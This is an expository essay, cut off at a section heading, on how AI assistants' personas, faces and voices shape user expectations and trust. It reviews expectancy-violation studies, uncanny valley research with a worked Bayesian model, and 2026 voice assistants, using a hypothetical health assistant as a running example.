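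Users typically made up their minds about an assistant after it had failed at an important task between two and six times. Sarah, a magazine editor, gave Siri the benefit of the doubt for a while and then concluded, "no, you're always going to be rubbish". After reaching a judgment, many users used their assistant only for reminders, alarms and the weather.

Sarah's verdict was about what the assistant could do in the future as well as what it could do now. Users who knew less about technology started with higher expectations, and after failures they were more likely to think the assistant couldn't learn, so they experimented less. They may therefore not notice when the system improves. A failure that users notice can replace expectations that are too high with ones that are too low, which makes users more likely to rely on the assistant too little.

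Not everyone reacted this way. Andy, a telecare adviser, had bought an iPhone specifically because he hoped Siri would help his clients, who had physical and mental health problems. He forgave its errors and kept trying. This fits Burgoon's idea that people interpret violations of their expectations more kindly when they expect something valuable from the other party, although Andy's professional need would also explain his persistence.

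The interviews also contain a rough comparison of personas. Siri seemed to have a personality, while users of Google Now treated it as a voice-operated search tool and never called it "he" or "she". Luger and Sellen judged that people had more accurate expectations of Google Now. However, only five participants used it, two of whom also used Siri, and the products differed in what they could do. One Google Now user, Emily, said it had never quite met her expectations, even after she lowered them.

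Disappointment can also affect what people think of the company behind an assistant. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments in which online participants imagined a problem with buying a camera and took it to a simulated customer-service chatbot. The chatbot was either "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and said "I", or "the Automated Customer Service Center". The researchers made some participants angry by adding delays and unhelpful phone calls to the story. In the cases below, the chatbot did not solve the problem.

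| Outcome | Jamie | Automated centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction, angry customers (1 to 5) | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| Satisfaction, neutral customers (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.16 |
| Opinion of the company, angry customers (1 to 7) | 4.28 | 5.06 |
| Intention to buy, angry customers (1 to 7) | 2.73 | 3.57 |

The difference for neutral customers could easily be due to chance. The differences for angry customers were statistically significant but small. Based on the published statistics, each accounted for roughly 2% to 3% of the variation.

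Crolic and colleagues attribute the effect to expectations. In one experiment with 171 usable responses, participants rated beforehand how far they expected the chatbot to take action and resolve their problem. On a seven-point scale, they expected more of Jamie (5.50) than of the automated centre (4.94). Afterwards they rated Jamie (3.88) and the centre (4.09) about equally, so Jamie fell further short of expectations. The shortfall did not depend on whether customers were angry, but only angry customers became less willing to buy from the company.

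The evidence for this explanation is mixed. A test of whether expectations mattered more to angry customers than to neutral ones was not statistically significant. In another experiment, Jamie's disadvantage disappeared when the chatbot solved the problem, as the explanation predicts, but this pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. Sad customers were more satisfied with Jamie than with the automated centre, so a human-like persona is not always a liability when things go wrong.

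Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 real chats with a telecommunications company's chatbot from 2016 and 2017, about 7.5% of which had a customer rating. Among customers who used angry words, those who called the chatbot by its name tended to give lower ratings. Every customer saw the same cartoon woman, so this is better evidence about how people treated the chatbot than about how the company had designed it.

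### Does it help to lower expectations in advance?

If inflated expectations cause disappointment, a designer could try to lower them before the user starts. Paepcke and Takayama (2010) tested this in *Judging a bot by its cover* by giving 24 people either high or low expectations of what a robot pet could do. The pet was either the dinosaur Pleo or the dog AIBO. They had predicted that high expectations would be self-fulfilling (assimilation), but people with low expectations were less disappointed and thought the robot more competent. With only about a dozen people in each expectation group, the result is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the larger travel-bot study.

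Warnings may also change how people cope with a failure. UC Santa Cruz's *Robotic etiquette* describes an experiment by the computer scientist Laurel Riek in which people worked with a robot to hang a large banner. The robot made planned mistakes, such as dropping its end. Participants who knew that it might malfunction recovered from the errors more quickly. This is one of the few results here about people's behavior and not just their feelings.

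In their last experiment, Crolic and colleagues had the chatbot warn customers that some situations were too complex for it and add, "please don't get your hopes too high". Without the warning, angry customers expected more of Jamie than of the automated centre (5.34 against 4.53). With it, they expected about the same of both (3.73 and 3.83), and Jamie no longer harmed their opinion of the company.

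Some companies already use a chatbot's introduction to keep expectations low. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) cites the workplace messaging service Slack, whose chatbot introduced itself as "a simple bot, with only a few tricks".

*Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) shows a less clear benefit from low expectations. The researchers used two robots: Pepper, whose face cannot move, and Furhat, a stationary head with a projected face that can change expression. In a preliminary study, 200 people watched a robot either do well in a restaurant or misunderstand people, interrupt them and shut down. Those who saw it do well rated its ability to perceive and interpret about one point higher on a seven-point scale.

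In the main study, another 415 people watched one of these videos and then a second video in which the same robot failed in a museum. It looked away from the person it was addressing and talked over someone. Furhat's speech also became garbled, and Pepper dropped something it was carrying. In half of the videos, the robot apologised and gave a reason for each failure.

When the robot gave no reason for its failures, people who had earlier seen it do well rated it about the same as those who had seen it do badly. High expectations would lead to harsher ratings under contrast and kinder ones under assimilation. Perhaps the failures were so obvious that everyone reached a similar view of the robot. The study may also have missed a difference, since it had only about 50 people in each group and was designed to detect large effects.

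Explanations helped somewhat more when expectations were low, but only for Furhat. People who had seen it do badly rated their satisfaction with its explanations 3.56 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who had seen it do well. For Pepper there was no reliable difference. The robots' different bodies could explain this, or an apology may do less to make up for a dropped object than for an interruption. Participants only watched other people deal with the robots, and their expectations came from the robot's track record, not its persona.

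### Do inflated expectations lead to overtrust?

These experiments show that a name, a face or a metaphor can change what people expect of an assistant. Beyond expectations, they mostly measured satisfaction, willingness to continue, intention to buy or opinion of a company. None of them counted how often people accepted a wrong answer, so they don't establish that a persona that promises too much makes people overtrust an assistant, or that a modest persona protects them. Khadpe and colleagues explicitly leave trustworthiness and failed tasks to future research.

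The missing step matters because a failure corrects a user's expectations only if the user notices it. A user who doesn't notice is left with the misplaced trust that Schramm and colleagues describe. Most of the failures in this section were hard to miss. A robot dropped its end of a banner, Siri opened a web search when asked a question, and a chatbot passed a customer on to someone else. Luger and Sellen complained that assistants revealed their limits mainly when they visibly failed, but a language model that gives a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph shows no visible sign of failure.

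The effect of unnoticed errors is easy to calculate. To a user who never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one,

apparent accuracy = 1 − (error rate × share of errors noticed).

If a user notices only a quarter of the errors made by the health assistant that gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, the assistant will seem 95% accurate. A user whom Dr Hale's white coat had led to expect 90% will be pleasantly surprised, even though the real figure of 80% is well below the promise. Under contrast, that surprise would even raise the assistant's rating. More experience like this would increase overtrust, because the user counts each missed error as a success.

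A persona might also affect how many errors people notice. EBSCO reports Burgoon's view that expectations are perceptual filters that influence how people process information. Someone who expects an assistant to be as competent as a doctor may check fewer of its answers and so find fewer mistakes. If the share of errors noticed fell from a quarter to a tenth, an assistant that is 80% accurate would seem 98% accurate instead of 95%, and users would have less reason to lower the expectations its persona had created.

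This suggests a way to reconcile assimilation and contrast. When people can easily see how well a system is doing, its performance should correct their expectations, and any surprise will affect their ratings. When they can't, they must rely mostly on what they already believed. The customer-service experiment fits the first claim. Jamie's face raised expectations by about half a point, but after a visibly inconclusive chat, people thought Jamie no more effective than the automated centre. The second claim is a plausible guess. To test it, researchers would need to vary both the persona and how easily users can spot errors, then count the wrong answers people accept.

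A modest persona could increase overtrust. In the travel-bot experiment, people who had read a low-competence metaphor ended up finding the bot more usable than those who had read a high-competence one. If that good opinion carried over to reliance, the low-competence group would have been less careful than the other group the next time they booked a flight, but nobody measured this.

### Is it accurate to undersell a capable assistant?

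Underselling improved the travel bot's ratings and removed Jamie's disadvantage with angry customers. The published averages show roughly whether it also made people's expectations more accurate. People rated the travel bot's usability on a five-point scale and Jamie's effectiveness on a seven-point scale.

| Presentation | Expected | Judged afterwards | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel bot, high-competence metaphor | 3.10 | 3.58 | +0.48 |
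| Travel bot, low-competence metaphor | 2.41 | 4.02 | +1.61 |
| Jamie, no warning | 5.34 | 3.71 | −1.63 |
| Jamie, with warning | 3.73 | 4.06 | +0.33 |

Jamie was a scripted chatbot that relied largely on menus and could not solve the customer's problem. The warning lowered expectations to roughly what Jamie delivered. A skilled person operated the travel bot, and the low-competence metaphors left people's expectations more than three times as far from their later judgement as the high-competence ones did. Underselling made expectations more accurate for the weak system and less accurate for the capable one, but users responded better to both. Higher satisfaction after a designer tones down a persona therefore doesn't show that users understand the system better.

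People's expectations may have coloured the ratings they gave afterwards, so those ratings are an imperfect standard. But the follow-up study included a control group who used the travel bot without reading a metaphor, and they judged it about as competent as a recent graduate. By that standard, too, "toddler" greatly understated the bot's competence.

A very modest persona, then, mostly inflates a capable assistant's ratings. It can also keep users from discovering what the assistant can do. The travel-bot experiment could not detect this problem because the researchers assigned everyone the same task, whereas people outside an experiment choose what to ask. Someone who believes that the health assistant is "a simple bot, with only a few tricks" might ask it for a pharmacy's opening hours and never find out that it can check whether two medicines clash.

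A more modest persona, such as a trainee, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because it lowers expectations for every task. That suited Jamie, whose abilities were limited in every task, but it would not suit the health assistant, which is much better at some tasks than others.

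## What does the uncanny valley show about human-like design?

If Dr Hale's face looks almost but not quite real, some users may find her creepy at first sight. The uncanny valley hypothesis describes this reaction, and many designers make robots that don't resemble humans to avoid it, according to Ueyama (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of the Uncanny Valley Effect*. But the hypothesis is about how people feel towards a figure, and a persona that feels comfortable can still give users the wrong idea of what a system can do.

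### Mori's proposal

The uncanny valley hypothesis comes from a 1970 essay by Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor in Tokyo. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorised English translation, describes a graph with human likeness on the horizontal axis and affinity on the vertical axis. An industrial robot arm sits near the start because it looks little like a person and people feel little affinity for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is partway up the first hill. Mori places a realistic prosthetic hand in the valley after that hill. The hand looks real at a glance, but anyone who shakes it feels a cold, limp grip, and affinity turns negative. Beyond the valley, affinity climbs to a second peak, where Mori places a healthy human being.

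Mori expected movement to make the peaks higher and the valley deeper. One robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial face muscles, and its smile turned creepy when slowed to half speed. Mori gave examples like this one but no measurements.

Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, because trying to reach the second could land them in the valley. He also predicted that people could be comfortable with a deliberately non-human design. His examples were glasses, which look nothing like eyeballs but can be charming, and a jointed wooden hand by a carver of Buddha statues, which isn't eerie although it has no fingerprints and keeps the colour of the wood. For the health assistant, this advice favours a robot icon or a stylised character over a photorealistic doctor. But neither axis of the graph represents ability, so users could like a character at the first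 peak even if it gives wrong answers.

Researchers disagree about what the graph's vertical axis measures. Mori labelled it *shinwakan*, an invented Japanese word that has been translated as familiarity, affinity, likability, warmth and rapport. *Bukimi*, his word for the feeling in the valley, is usually translated as "eeriness". Chattopadhyay and MacDorman (2016), in *Familiar faces rendered strange*, point out that "familiarity" doesn't fit the graph, because the curve falls below zero and nothing can be less familiar than something completely new. "Likability" doesn't fit well either, because people can dislike a film villain without finding the actor eerie. Earlier research they cite also found a correlation of 0.73 between likability and human likeness, which is the horizontal axis, so a study that asks only about liking may partly be measuring human likeness again.

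### Why would an almost-human figure feel eerie?

One explanation for the uncanny valley is category ambiguity. In *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley*, Burleigh and Schoenherr (2015) describe the idea that people try to sort figures into "human" and "non-human", and have a strong negative feeling when this is difficult. If so, the figures that are hardest to classify should be the eeriest, but the evidence is mostly against this. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* cites two studies in which people reacted positively to ambiguous images near the human end of the scale. Chattopadhyay and MacDorman report that in their own earlier experiment, greater uncertainty about what a figure was did not make it eerier.

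The perceptual mismatch account has more support. It holds that a figure is eerie because its features differ in how human or realistic they look, as when a face has human skin and computer-drawn eyes. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015) compared the rival explanations in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* and found good support for this one, though they call it only "one road" to the valley.

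The uncanny valley may have several causes. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, tested nine classes of theory by having 136 people rate ten kinds of picture. The theory that people recognise faces by the arrangement of their features correctly predicted eight of the nine significant effects. So did the theory that unusual features are more disturbing the more human a thing looks. A third theory, which treats eeriness as a defence against threats such as disease, predicted seven. These results are too close to show which theory is right.

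Another explanation, which could apply even to a chatbot with no face, concerns the mind that people attribute to a machine. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) describes Gray and Wegner's proposal that people find a machine uncanny if it seems to have conscious experiences, and a human uncanny if they seem to lack them. Consistent with this, one experiment in *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025) found that a character that expressed its own feelings, such as hunger, seemed more uncanny than one that recognised the user's feelings.

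Another experiment suggests that too little mind can also be a problem. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes a study in which 134 people saw either a human-like figure or a text interface, and read that either a simple algorithm or a complex AI was behind it. The human-like figure was notably eerie when paired with the simple algorithm. This resembles an expectancy violation, but the expectation is about what kind of thing the assistant is rather than how well it does a task. The two experiments also give conflicting guidance for 2026. A more capable system could make Dr Hale less eerie, because her apparent mind would match her human-like face, or more eerie, because a machine would seem to have a mind.

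### Moore's mathematical model

*A Bayesian explanation of the 'Uncanny Valley' effect and related psychological phenomena* (Moore, 2012) combines category ambiguity and mismatch in a single model. It builds on the perceptual magnet effect, in which people's perception of a thing shifts towards the centre of the category they think it belongs to. Two things on either side of a category boundary therefore seem more different than they are. According to Moore's summary in *Autonomous Social Agents*, when perception distorts a figure's cues by different amounts, the viewer feels a tension that may come across as eeriness.

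Suppose the health assistant has a fairly human face and a rather mechanical voice. The table uses Ueyama's restatement of the model and Ueyama's value of α. The other numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | How human-like a cue physically is, from 0 to 1 | Face 0.8, voice 0.3 |
| H | How human-like the cue seems to the user | Calculated below |
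| C | A category the user knows | Machine or human, equally common |
| μ | The centre of a category | Machine 0, human 1 |
| σc | How much the members of a category vary | 0.2 for both |
| σs | How uncertain the user's perception of a cue is | 0.2 for both |
| D | How far perception shifts the cue | Calculated below |
| V | Tension: how much the shifts differ between cues | Calculated below |
| p(S) | How common a cue like this is | Average of 0.50 |
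| α | The user's sensitivity to tension | 150 |
| F | Affinity | Calculated below |

The user first judges which category each cue belongs to. The model represents each category as a bell curve with variance σc² + σs², so the machine and human categories overlap. Bayes' rule then gives P(C|S), the probability of a category given the cue. The probability of the human category is 97.7% for the face but only 7.6% for the voice.

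Each category pulls the cue towards its centre, in proportion to its probability. The user's expected perception is

E(H|S) = the sum, over both categories, of P(C|S) × (σc²S + σs²μ) / (σc² + σs²).

Because σc and σs are equal here, each category pulls the cue exactly halfway to its centre. For the face, the human category gives 0.9 and the machine category 0.4. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.889, so the face seems more human than it is. The same calculation gives 0.188 for the voice, which seems more mechanical than it is. The shifts are

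D(S) = E(H|S) − S,

or +0.089 for the face and −0.112 for the voice. Tension is the variance of these shifts, meaning the average of their squares minus the square of their average. It comes to 0.01006. Affinity is then

F = p(S) − αV = 0.50 − 1.51 = −1.01.

Other combinations of face and voice give quite different results:

| Face | Voice | Tension | Affinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.56 |
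| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01006 | −1.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | Almost 0 | 0.71 |

The first three rows show what the model does well. Either persona is acceptable if its face and voice match, but a mixture of the two is much worse than either. This is the basis of Moore's design rule that a voice should suit the rest of the machine.

The last row is harder to believe because it pairs a perfect human face with a completely mechanical voice, yet has the highest affinity of the four. Each cue is at the centre of its own category, so perception shifts neither of them and there is no tension. With these values, the model predicts eeriness when cues are ambiguous in different ways rather than when they clash most.

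Ueyama's own values produce a curve much closer to Mori's graph. The human category is narrow (a standard deviation of 0.05) and the category for everything else is broad (0.5). Both cues are equally human-like, but the user perceives one less clearly than the other. Affinity is then 0.09 at a human likeness of 0, 0.34 at 0.4, −0.08 at 0.7 and 2.13 at 1.

A modeller can adjust the numbers to get a valley, so the resemblance is not evidence that the model is right. With α at 50 instead of 150, affinity for the mismatched health assistant would be about zero. Ueyama moved the centre of the human category from 1 to 1.25, which turned the valley into a cliff with no second peak, and offered this as a hypothesis about how autistic people respond to human-like figures.

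*The uncanny valley* (Meah and Moore, 2014) reports experimental support for the idea that misaligned cues cause the effect. Chattopadhyay and MacDorman tested the model in more detail with 365 students. They made computer-generated versions of six people, two animals and four objects, and blended each with a photograph of the original. In some pictures, all the features were equally realistic. In others, some features were more realistic than the rest, such as a person's eyes and mouth compared with the skin and nose.

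Inconsistent realism made people and animals look eerier but had no reliable effect on how eerie objects such as a camera or a washing machine looked. Moore's equation can't explain this difference because none of its terms depend on whether the thing has a face. Chattopadhyay and MacDorman therefore replaced its p(S) term with participants' ratings of how familiar each picture looked, and the revised model followed the eeriness ratings closely, especially for humans.

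The revision makes the success less impressive because the familiarity and eeriness scales overlap. The familiarity scale ran from "rarely seen" to "common", among other pairs, and the eeriness scale from "ordinary" to "creepy". Ratings on one should therefore predict ratings on the other fairly well, even if the theory of tension is wrong. For animals, eeriness also rose most when one set of features was entirely real and the other entirely computer-made, with standardised effects of 0.45 and 0.49. The worked example, in which the categories are cleanly separated, would predict almost no tension there, so simple mismatch explains that result better.

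### How good is the evidence for a valley?

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, seem to disagree. Diel and colleagues combined 247 effect sizes from 72 studies and found a large average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. They also compared the ways researchers had created the figures that people judged.

| How researchers created the figures | Average effect |
| --- | --- |
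| Distorting a face's features or proportions | 1.46 |
| Selecting existing robots, characters and people | 1.20 |
| Rendering a figure with more or less realism | 0.99 |
| Blending one image gradually into another | 0.94 |

Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, found no drop in liking as robots became more human-like. They pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of real robots on standard five-point scales. Liking rose with human likeness from low to medium levels and then levelled off. But almost no average human-likeness ratings were above 3.5, and the median was 2.61. A third of the evaluations were of Nao, a small humanoid that some participants in an earlier experiment may have seen as a toy. Mara and colleagues conclude that they can neither confirm nor reject the drop, because hardly any of the robots were human-like enough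 to be in the range where it is expected.

Even the levelling off is uncertain, because it occurs at about 75% of the human-likeness scale, where the data are scarce. Human likeness also explained only about 5% of the variation in liking between samples. Movement made robots seem more human-like but not more likeable. Contrary to Mori's prediction, it also did not change the shape of the curve, although only 19 of the results were for robots that stayed still.

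The two results are compatible. Diel and colleagues included distorted faces and blended images, which researchers can place anywhere on the scale, while Mara and colleagues included only robots built by 2020. Together, the results suggest that near-human figures can be very unpleasant, but most real robots weren't near-human. Designers also can't use the large average effect to predict how eerie a particular persona will be, because it comes partly from faces that researchers distorted to look wrong, which companies try to avoid when they make avatars.

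Evidence about assistants that people talk to is weaker still. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* reviews 29 studies in which a total of 4,153 users talked or played a game with an animated character. Its summary table marks the effect as present in eight studies and "not clear" in the other 21. The reviewers rated the quality of 17 studies as weak and 12 as moderate, and none of the studies followed users over time. They also excluded characters that looked like machines or pets, so the review can't show whether users would have been more comfortable with those.

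### Does eeriness reduce trust?

The uncanny valley might have some value as a safety feature if eerie personas made people more careful. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of eeriness and trust, 41 of which tested the link between them. Seventeen reported a direct effect, 24 reported an indirect or conditional effect, and 10 reported no effect, with ten studies counted in two groups. The reviewers accepted each study's own interpretation of its results, so these counts may overstate the evidence for a link.

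An investment game by Mathur and Reichling provides some of the best evidence for a direct effect. Participants saw a picture of a robot's face and decided how much virtual money, up to $100, to entrust to it. The amounts followed roughly the same curve as liking, with less money for faces in the valley. The game measured a decision, not just an opinion. However, participants had only the picture to go on, and people who can see a system's work may pay less attention to its face.

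Another experiment used a virtual doctor much like Dr Hale. Dai and MacDorman showed 441 people a consultation with the doctor in one of five versions, including a real person, a 3D animation and a cartoon. People rated the 3D animation eerier than the cartoon or the real doctor, but eeriness did not significantly affect how competent the doctor seemed or whether people intended to follow the advice. A friendly, empathetic manner increased that intention. Alipour and colleagues note that the study was too small to detect an effect of the doctor's appearance on people's intention to follow the advice, so a modest effect remains possible.

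The reaction also varies with age. In a study of 255 people, young and middle-aged adults trusted nearly human robot faces less, but among people aged 60 to 87, trust kept rising with human likeness. If that holds for on-screen doctors, an eerie face would do least to make older users cautious, and they probably take the most medicines.

Most of this research does not resemble everyday use of an assistant. In 42 of the 53 studies, participants only viewed pictures or videos, or read transcripts or descriptions. Forty-six studies measured trust only by what people said. The other seven recorded decisions, but mostly used pictures or hypothetical scenarios, and none objectively measured trust during a live interaction. Alipour and colleagues sorted the outcomes into trust, related beliefs such as perceived competence, and intentions such as willingness to follow advice. None of these outcomes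 shows whether people rejected wrong answers and accepted right ones.

### Why eeriness is a poor warning

Suppose eeriness does reduce reliance, and a slightly unnatural face makes Dr Hale's users a sixth less likely to accept any answer. Their figures from the earlier example would then change as follows:

| | Comfortable Dr Hale | Eerie Dr Hale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 60 |
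| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 | 10 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 14% | 14% |
| Sound decisions in all (of 100) | 80 | 70 |

Users would avoid two errors but lose twelve correct answers. The share of wrong answers among those they accept would stay the same, because the face is equally eerie whether Dr Hale is adding up doses correctly or miscounting pills in a photograph. Eeriness would improve calibration only if the face were eerier when the answer was wrong, and neither Mori's proposal nor Moore's model links eeriness to answer quality.

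People can also have the uncanny reaction before they know anything about a system's accuracy. *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* reports that seeing a figure for a twentieth of a second can be enough. The reaction can then fade for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In an experiment that Alipour and colleagues describe, 48 people met a robot whose projected face the researchers had altered to look uncanny. Their discomfort fell after the robot introduced itself in a two-minute recording, although an introduction tells users very little about how often a system is wrong.

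Eeriness may once have been a rough guide to quality, since a developer who could not produce a convincing face probably could not produce a reliable assistant either. That connection is weak when a company can put the same avatar on a small, cheap language model or a large one. Realistic avatars may also no longer seem eerie. Alipour and colleagues describe a 2024 survey of 280 people who watched videos of two kinds of digital human. They found the older kind eerie but not the newer, hyper-realistic kind, although its behaviour was still not fully convincing. They were also more willing to buy from the newer kind.

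Advice on avoiding the uncanny valley could make users' expectations less accurate. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* gives designers a checklist that recommends polished faces, natural pauses, attentive nods, expressive speech and empathetic phrases. These human-like cues may well make a character more pleasant, but people tend to expect machines that look more human to perceive better. If Dr Hale were designed to follow the whole checklist, users would have more reason to think she could examine a photograph, and no unease to make them hesitate when she got it wrong.

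This doesn't mean a designer should keep a persona slightly eerie for safety. The calculation and the investment game suggest that users of an eerie persona end up with fewer correct answers and that some may stop using it. Mori's advice to choose a non-human design is a reasonable way to avoid discomfort, but users still need some other sign that the assistant is bad at counting pills.

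## How does a voice change what people expect of an assistant?

If the health assistant answers the phone, callers have no face or icon to go by, so they use the voice to judge who or what is speaking and how much it knows.

### What a voice conveys

The most obvious property of a voice is naturalness, or how closely it resembles a person's. Pitch and timbre also suggest the speaker's size, age and sex, but neither they nor naturalness shows how often an assistant is right. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) cites research in which listeners attributed gender, race and age even to computer-generated voices.

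Accent can affect decisions as well as impressions. In a 2018 study described in the same paper, people invested more money in a system with a standard southern British accent than in systems with regional accents such as Liverpool's or Birmingham's, but only when the system was giving them good returns. Hall (2026) reports in *Wey aye, man* that Google's Gemini assistant gained regional British voices in November 2026, including Liverpool and Birmingham accents. Switching between these voices may change how much a user relies on the answers, even though their accuracy presumably stays the same.

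Listeners can learn something from a person's hesitation, breathing and response delay because of what causes them. A doctor who pauses before saying that two medicines are safe together may be unsure, and an audible breath comes from lungs. A speech system can produce the same cues without those causes. It can also omit the cues, so it may state an invented drug dose in the same confident tone as a correct one.

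### What assistants sound like in 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode, which listens and speaks at the same time. It can say "mhmm" or "got it", wait while the user thinks, and handle interruptions. More than 150 million people talk or dictate to ChatGPT each week. Google released Gemini 4 Live on 2 December 2026 with more than 2,000 voices (Li and Crew, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*). In Google's tests, it started speaking within 0.39 seconds (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation*).

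These systems also react to how the user sounds. In Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Wu and Ding (2026) write that the company's March 2026 model recognised pitch and pace better than an earlier model and adjusted its responses better to frustration or confusion. A caller who assumes the health assistant will notice confusion, as a nurse would, is therefore more likely to be right than a few years ago. But Wu and Ding give no figure for how often the model notices.

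The model that speaks to the user may not be the one that works out the answer. When a question needs a web search or deeper reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a stronger text model and can keep talking in the meantime. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the speaking models scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking, one of the models they could delegate to at launch, on several tests of intelligence. Users hear the same voice whichever model produces the answer. The voice may say "got it" before the stronger model has done any work, and because the conversation keeps flowing, a pause is now a weaker sign that a question is hard.

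Other companies can build assistants with the same voice. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that developers can set its tone, pace and style and choose which model does the reasoning. OpenAI suggests a model called Luna for high-volume tasks such as scheduling and the more powerful Astra for complex problems. Two pharmacies could therefore have phone assistants that sound identical but differ greatly in ability.

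### The habitability gap and the weakest-ability rule

The speech researcher Roger Moore thinks a very human-like voice can make a machine harder to use. His paper *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (2016) begins with a curve that Mike Phillips presented in 2006, showing how a speech system's usability changes as it becomes more flexible. A phone menu that accepts only "balance" or "transfer" is limited, but callers know what to say. Usability rises as the system accepts freer language, then falls sharply once users no longer know what they can and can't say. Moore calls this drop the habitability gap.

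Moore cites a survey in which only 13% of respondents used a voice assistant such as Siri every day, while 46% had tried one once and given up. The survey is consistent with the argument but is weak evidence for it, because people blamed inaccuracy and lack of privacy rather than not knowing what to say.

Moore's solution is to match all parts of a system to the part that performs worst. If an assistant understands little, it should not have a natural human voice, because the voice would suggest that it understands a lot. In *A ‘Canny’ Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces*, Moore (2019) extends the rule to a device's look, voice, behaviour and thinking. The voice should suit the device's size and material, and the device should speak in sentences only as complex as its cognitive abilities justify. A small plastic speaker that understands a few commands would then have a small, plastic-sounding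 voice and speak in short sentences.

One objection is that users will get used to a mismatch. Moore replied that this takes sustained exposure, whereas first encounters affect whether people come back at all. That was a good answer in 2016, but it is less convincing today because so many people talk to assistants regularly. It still applies to a patient who calls a health line for the first time.

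The rule made most sense for the speech systems of its time, in which one part recognised the words, the next interpreted them and a third spoke the reply. Suppose recognition succeeds 95% of the time, interpretation 70% and speech output 99%. The system can't succeed more than 70% of the time, and if the errors are independent it will succeed about 66% of the time (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.99). A voice that led users to expect 99% success would therefore mislead them on every request.

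Some of a current assistant's abilities don't depend on one another. Adding up three doses doesn't require interpreting a photograph, so weak vision does not limit the assistant's arithmetic. If designers matched the voice to the weakest ability, and users expected that level on every task, users would underestimate the assistant at everything else. The table shows by how many percentage points, using the strict scores from *Humanity's First Exam*.

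| Model | Maths and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 21 | 21 | 12 | 0 |

By this measure, the rule would have a small downside for GPT-6.2 Astra and a large one for the other two. Even Astra's result depends on using four broad categories, because finer ones would reveal a narrow task that it almost always fails. The rule would then give a very capable assistant a toy-like voice.

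The rule is still useful when applied to one task at a time. Counting pills in a photograph does depend on vision, so the health assistant should present its count less confidently than its dose calculation, even though it gives both in the same voice. This extends Moore's idea. Neither of Moore's papers tests it, as both are position papers that argue from theory and earlier research.

Moore also argued, more pessimistically, that sustained, productive conversation with a machine might be impossible outside narrow fields with experienced users. People understand each other partly by working out what the other person is thinking, which they can do because they share bodies, experiences and social customs. Moore believed that robots could not do their side of this. Assistants now hold long conversations on almost any subject, so the prediction is outdated.

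Users can say almost anything to such an assistant and get a sensible-sounding reply. They are less likely to wonder what they can say, but they may still not know which replies to trust.

How people speak to a machine also suggests what they expect of it. Moore mentions Clifford Nass and Scott Brave's observation that people addressed poor speech recognisers as they would address non-native listeners. In OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, an executive at the review site Yelp says that callers to its GPT-Live phone service are "speaking fuller, more natural sentences". This is a customer's testimonial, not an experiment, but it suggests that callers now expect the machine to understand them.

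### Does speech make an answer seem more accurate?

*Believing Anthropomorphism* separated the effect of adding speech from the effect of the word "I". In the study, 2,165 US adults asked a simulated language model 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the same answers as text on a screen, and about half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Separately, the answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

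| Measure | Adding speech | "I" instead of "the system" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How human-like the system seemed | Higher | No reliable effect |
| Accuracy of the answers | Higher | Higher for medication, lower for careers |
| Risk of relying on a wrong answer | No reliable effect | Lower for medication, higher for careers |
| Overall trustworthiness of the system | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

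People rated the same information as more accurate when they could also hear it. The gain was larger than average for health questions and smaller than average for medication and careers. Despite the higher ratings, speech did not reliably change whether people said they would check the answers against other sources, though what they said may not match what they would do.

Using "I" improved the ratings in only one of the five subjects, medication. The researchers speculate that it made the system seem like an expert on medication, whereas it made career advice sound like personal opinion. That would be a problem for Dr Hale, since mistakes about medication can be dangerous. However, the two versions differed only in a short opening phrase that participants saw 20 times and may have stopped noticing. An assistant that says "I think" or "I'd be careful" throughout a conversation could have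 a larger effect.

Participants who saw the system as more human-like also tended to rate it as more trustworthy, yet speech raised ratings of human-likeness without raising ratings of overall trustworthiness. The two ratings may be correlated because some people rate everything more generously. Participants didn't choose their questions or act on the answers, so the experiment can't show whether speech makes people accept more wrong advice.

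### Does the voice have to match the body and the words?

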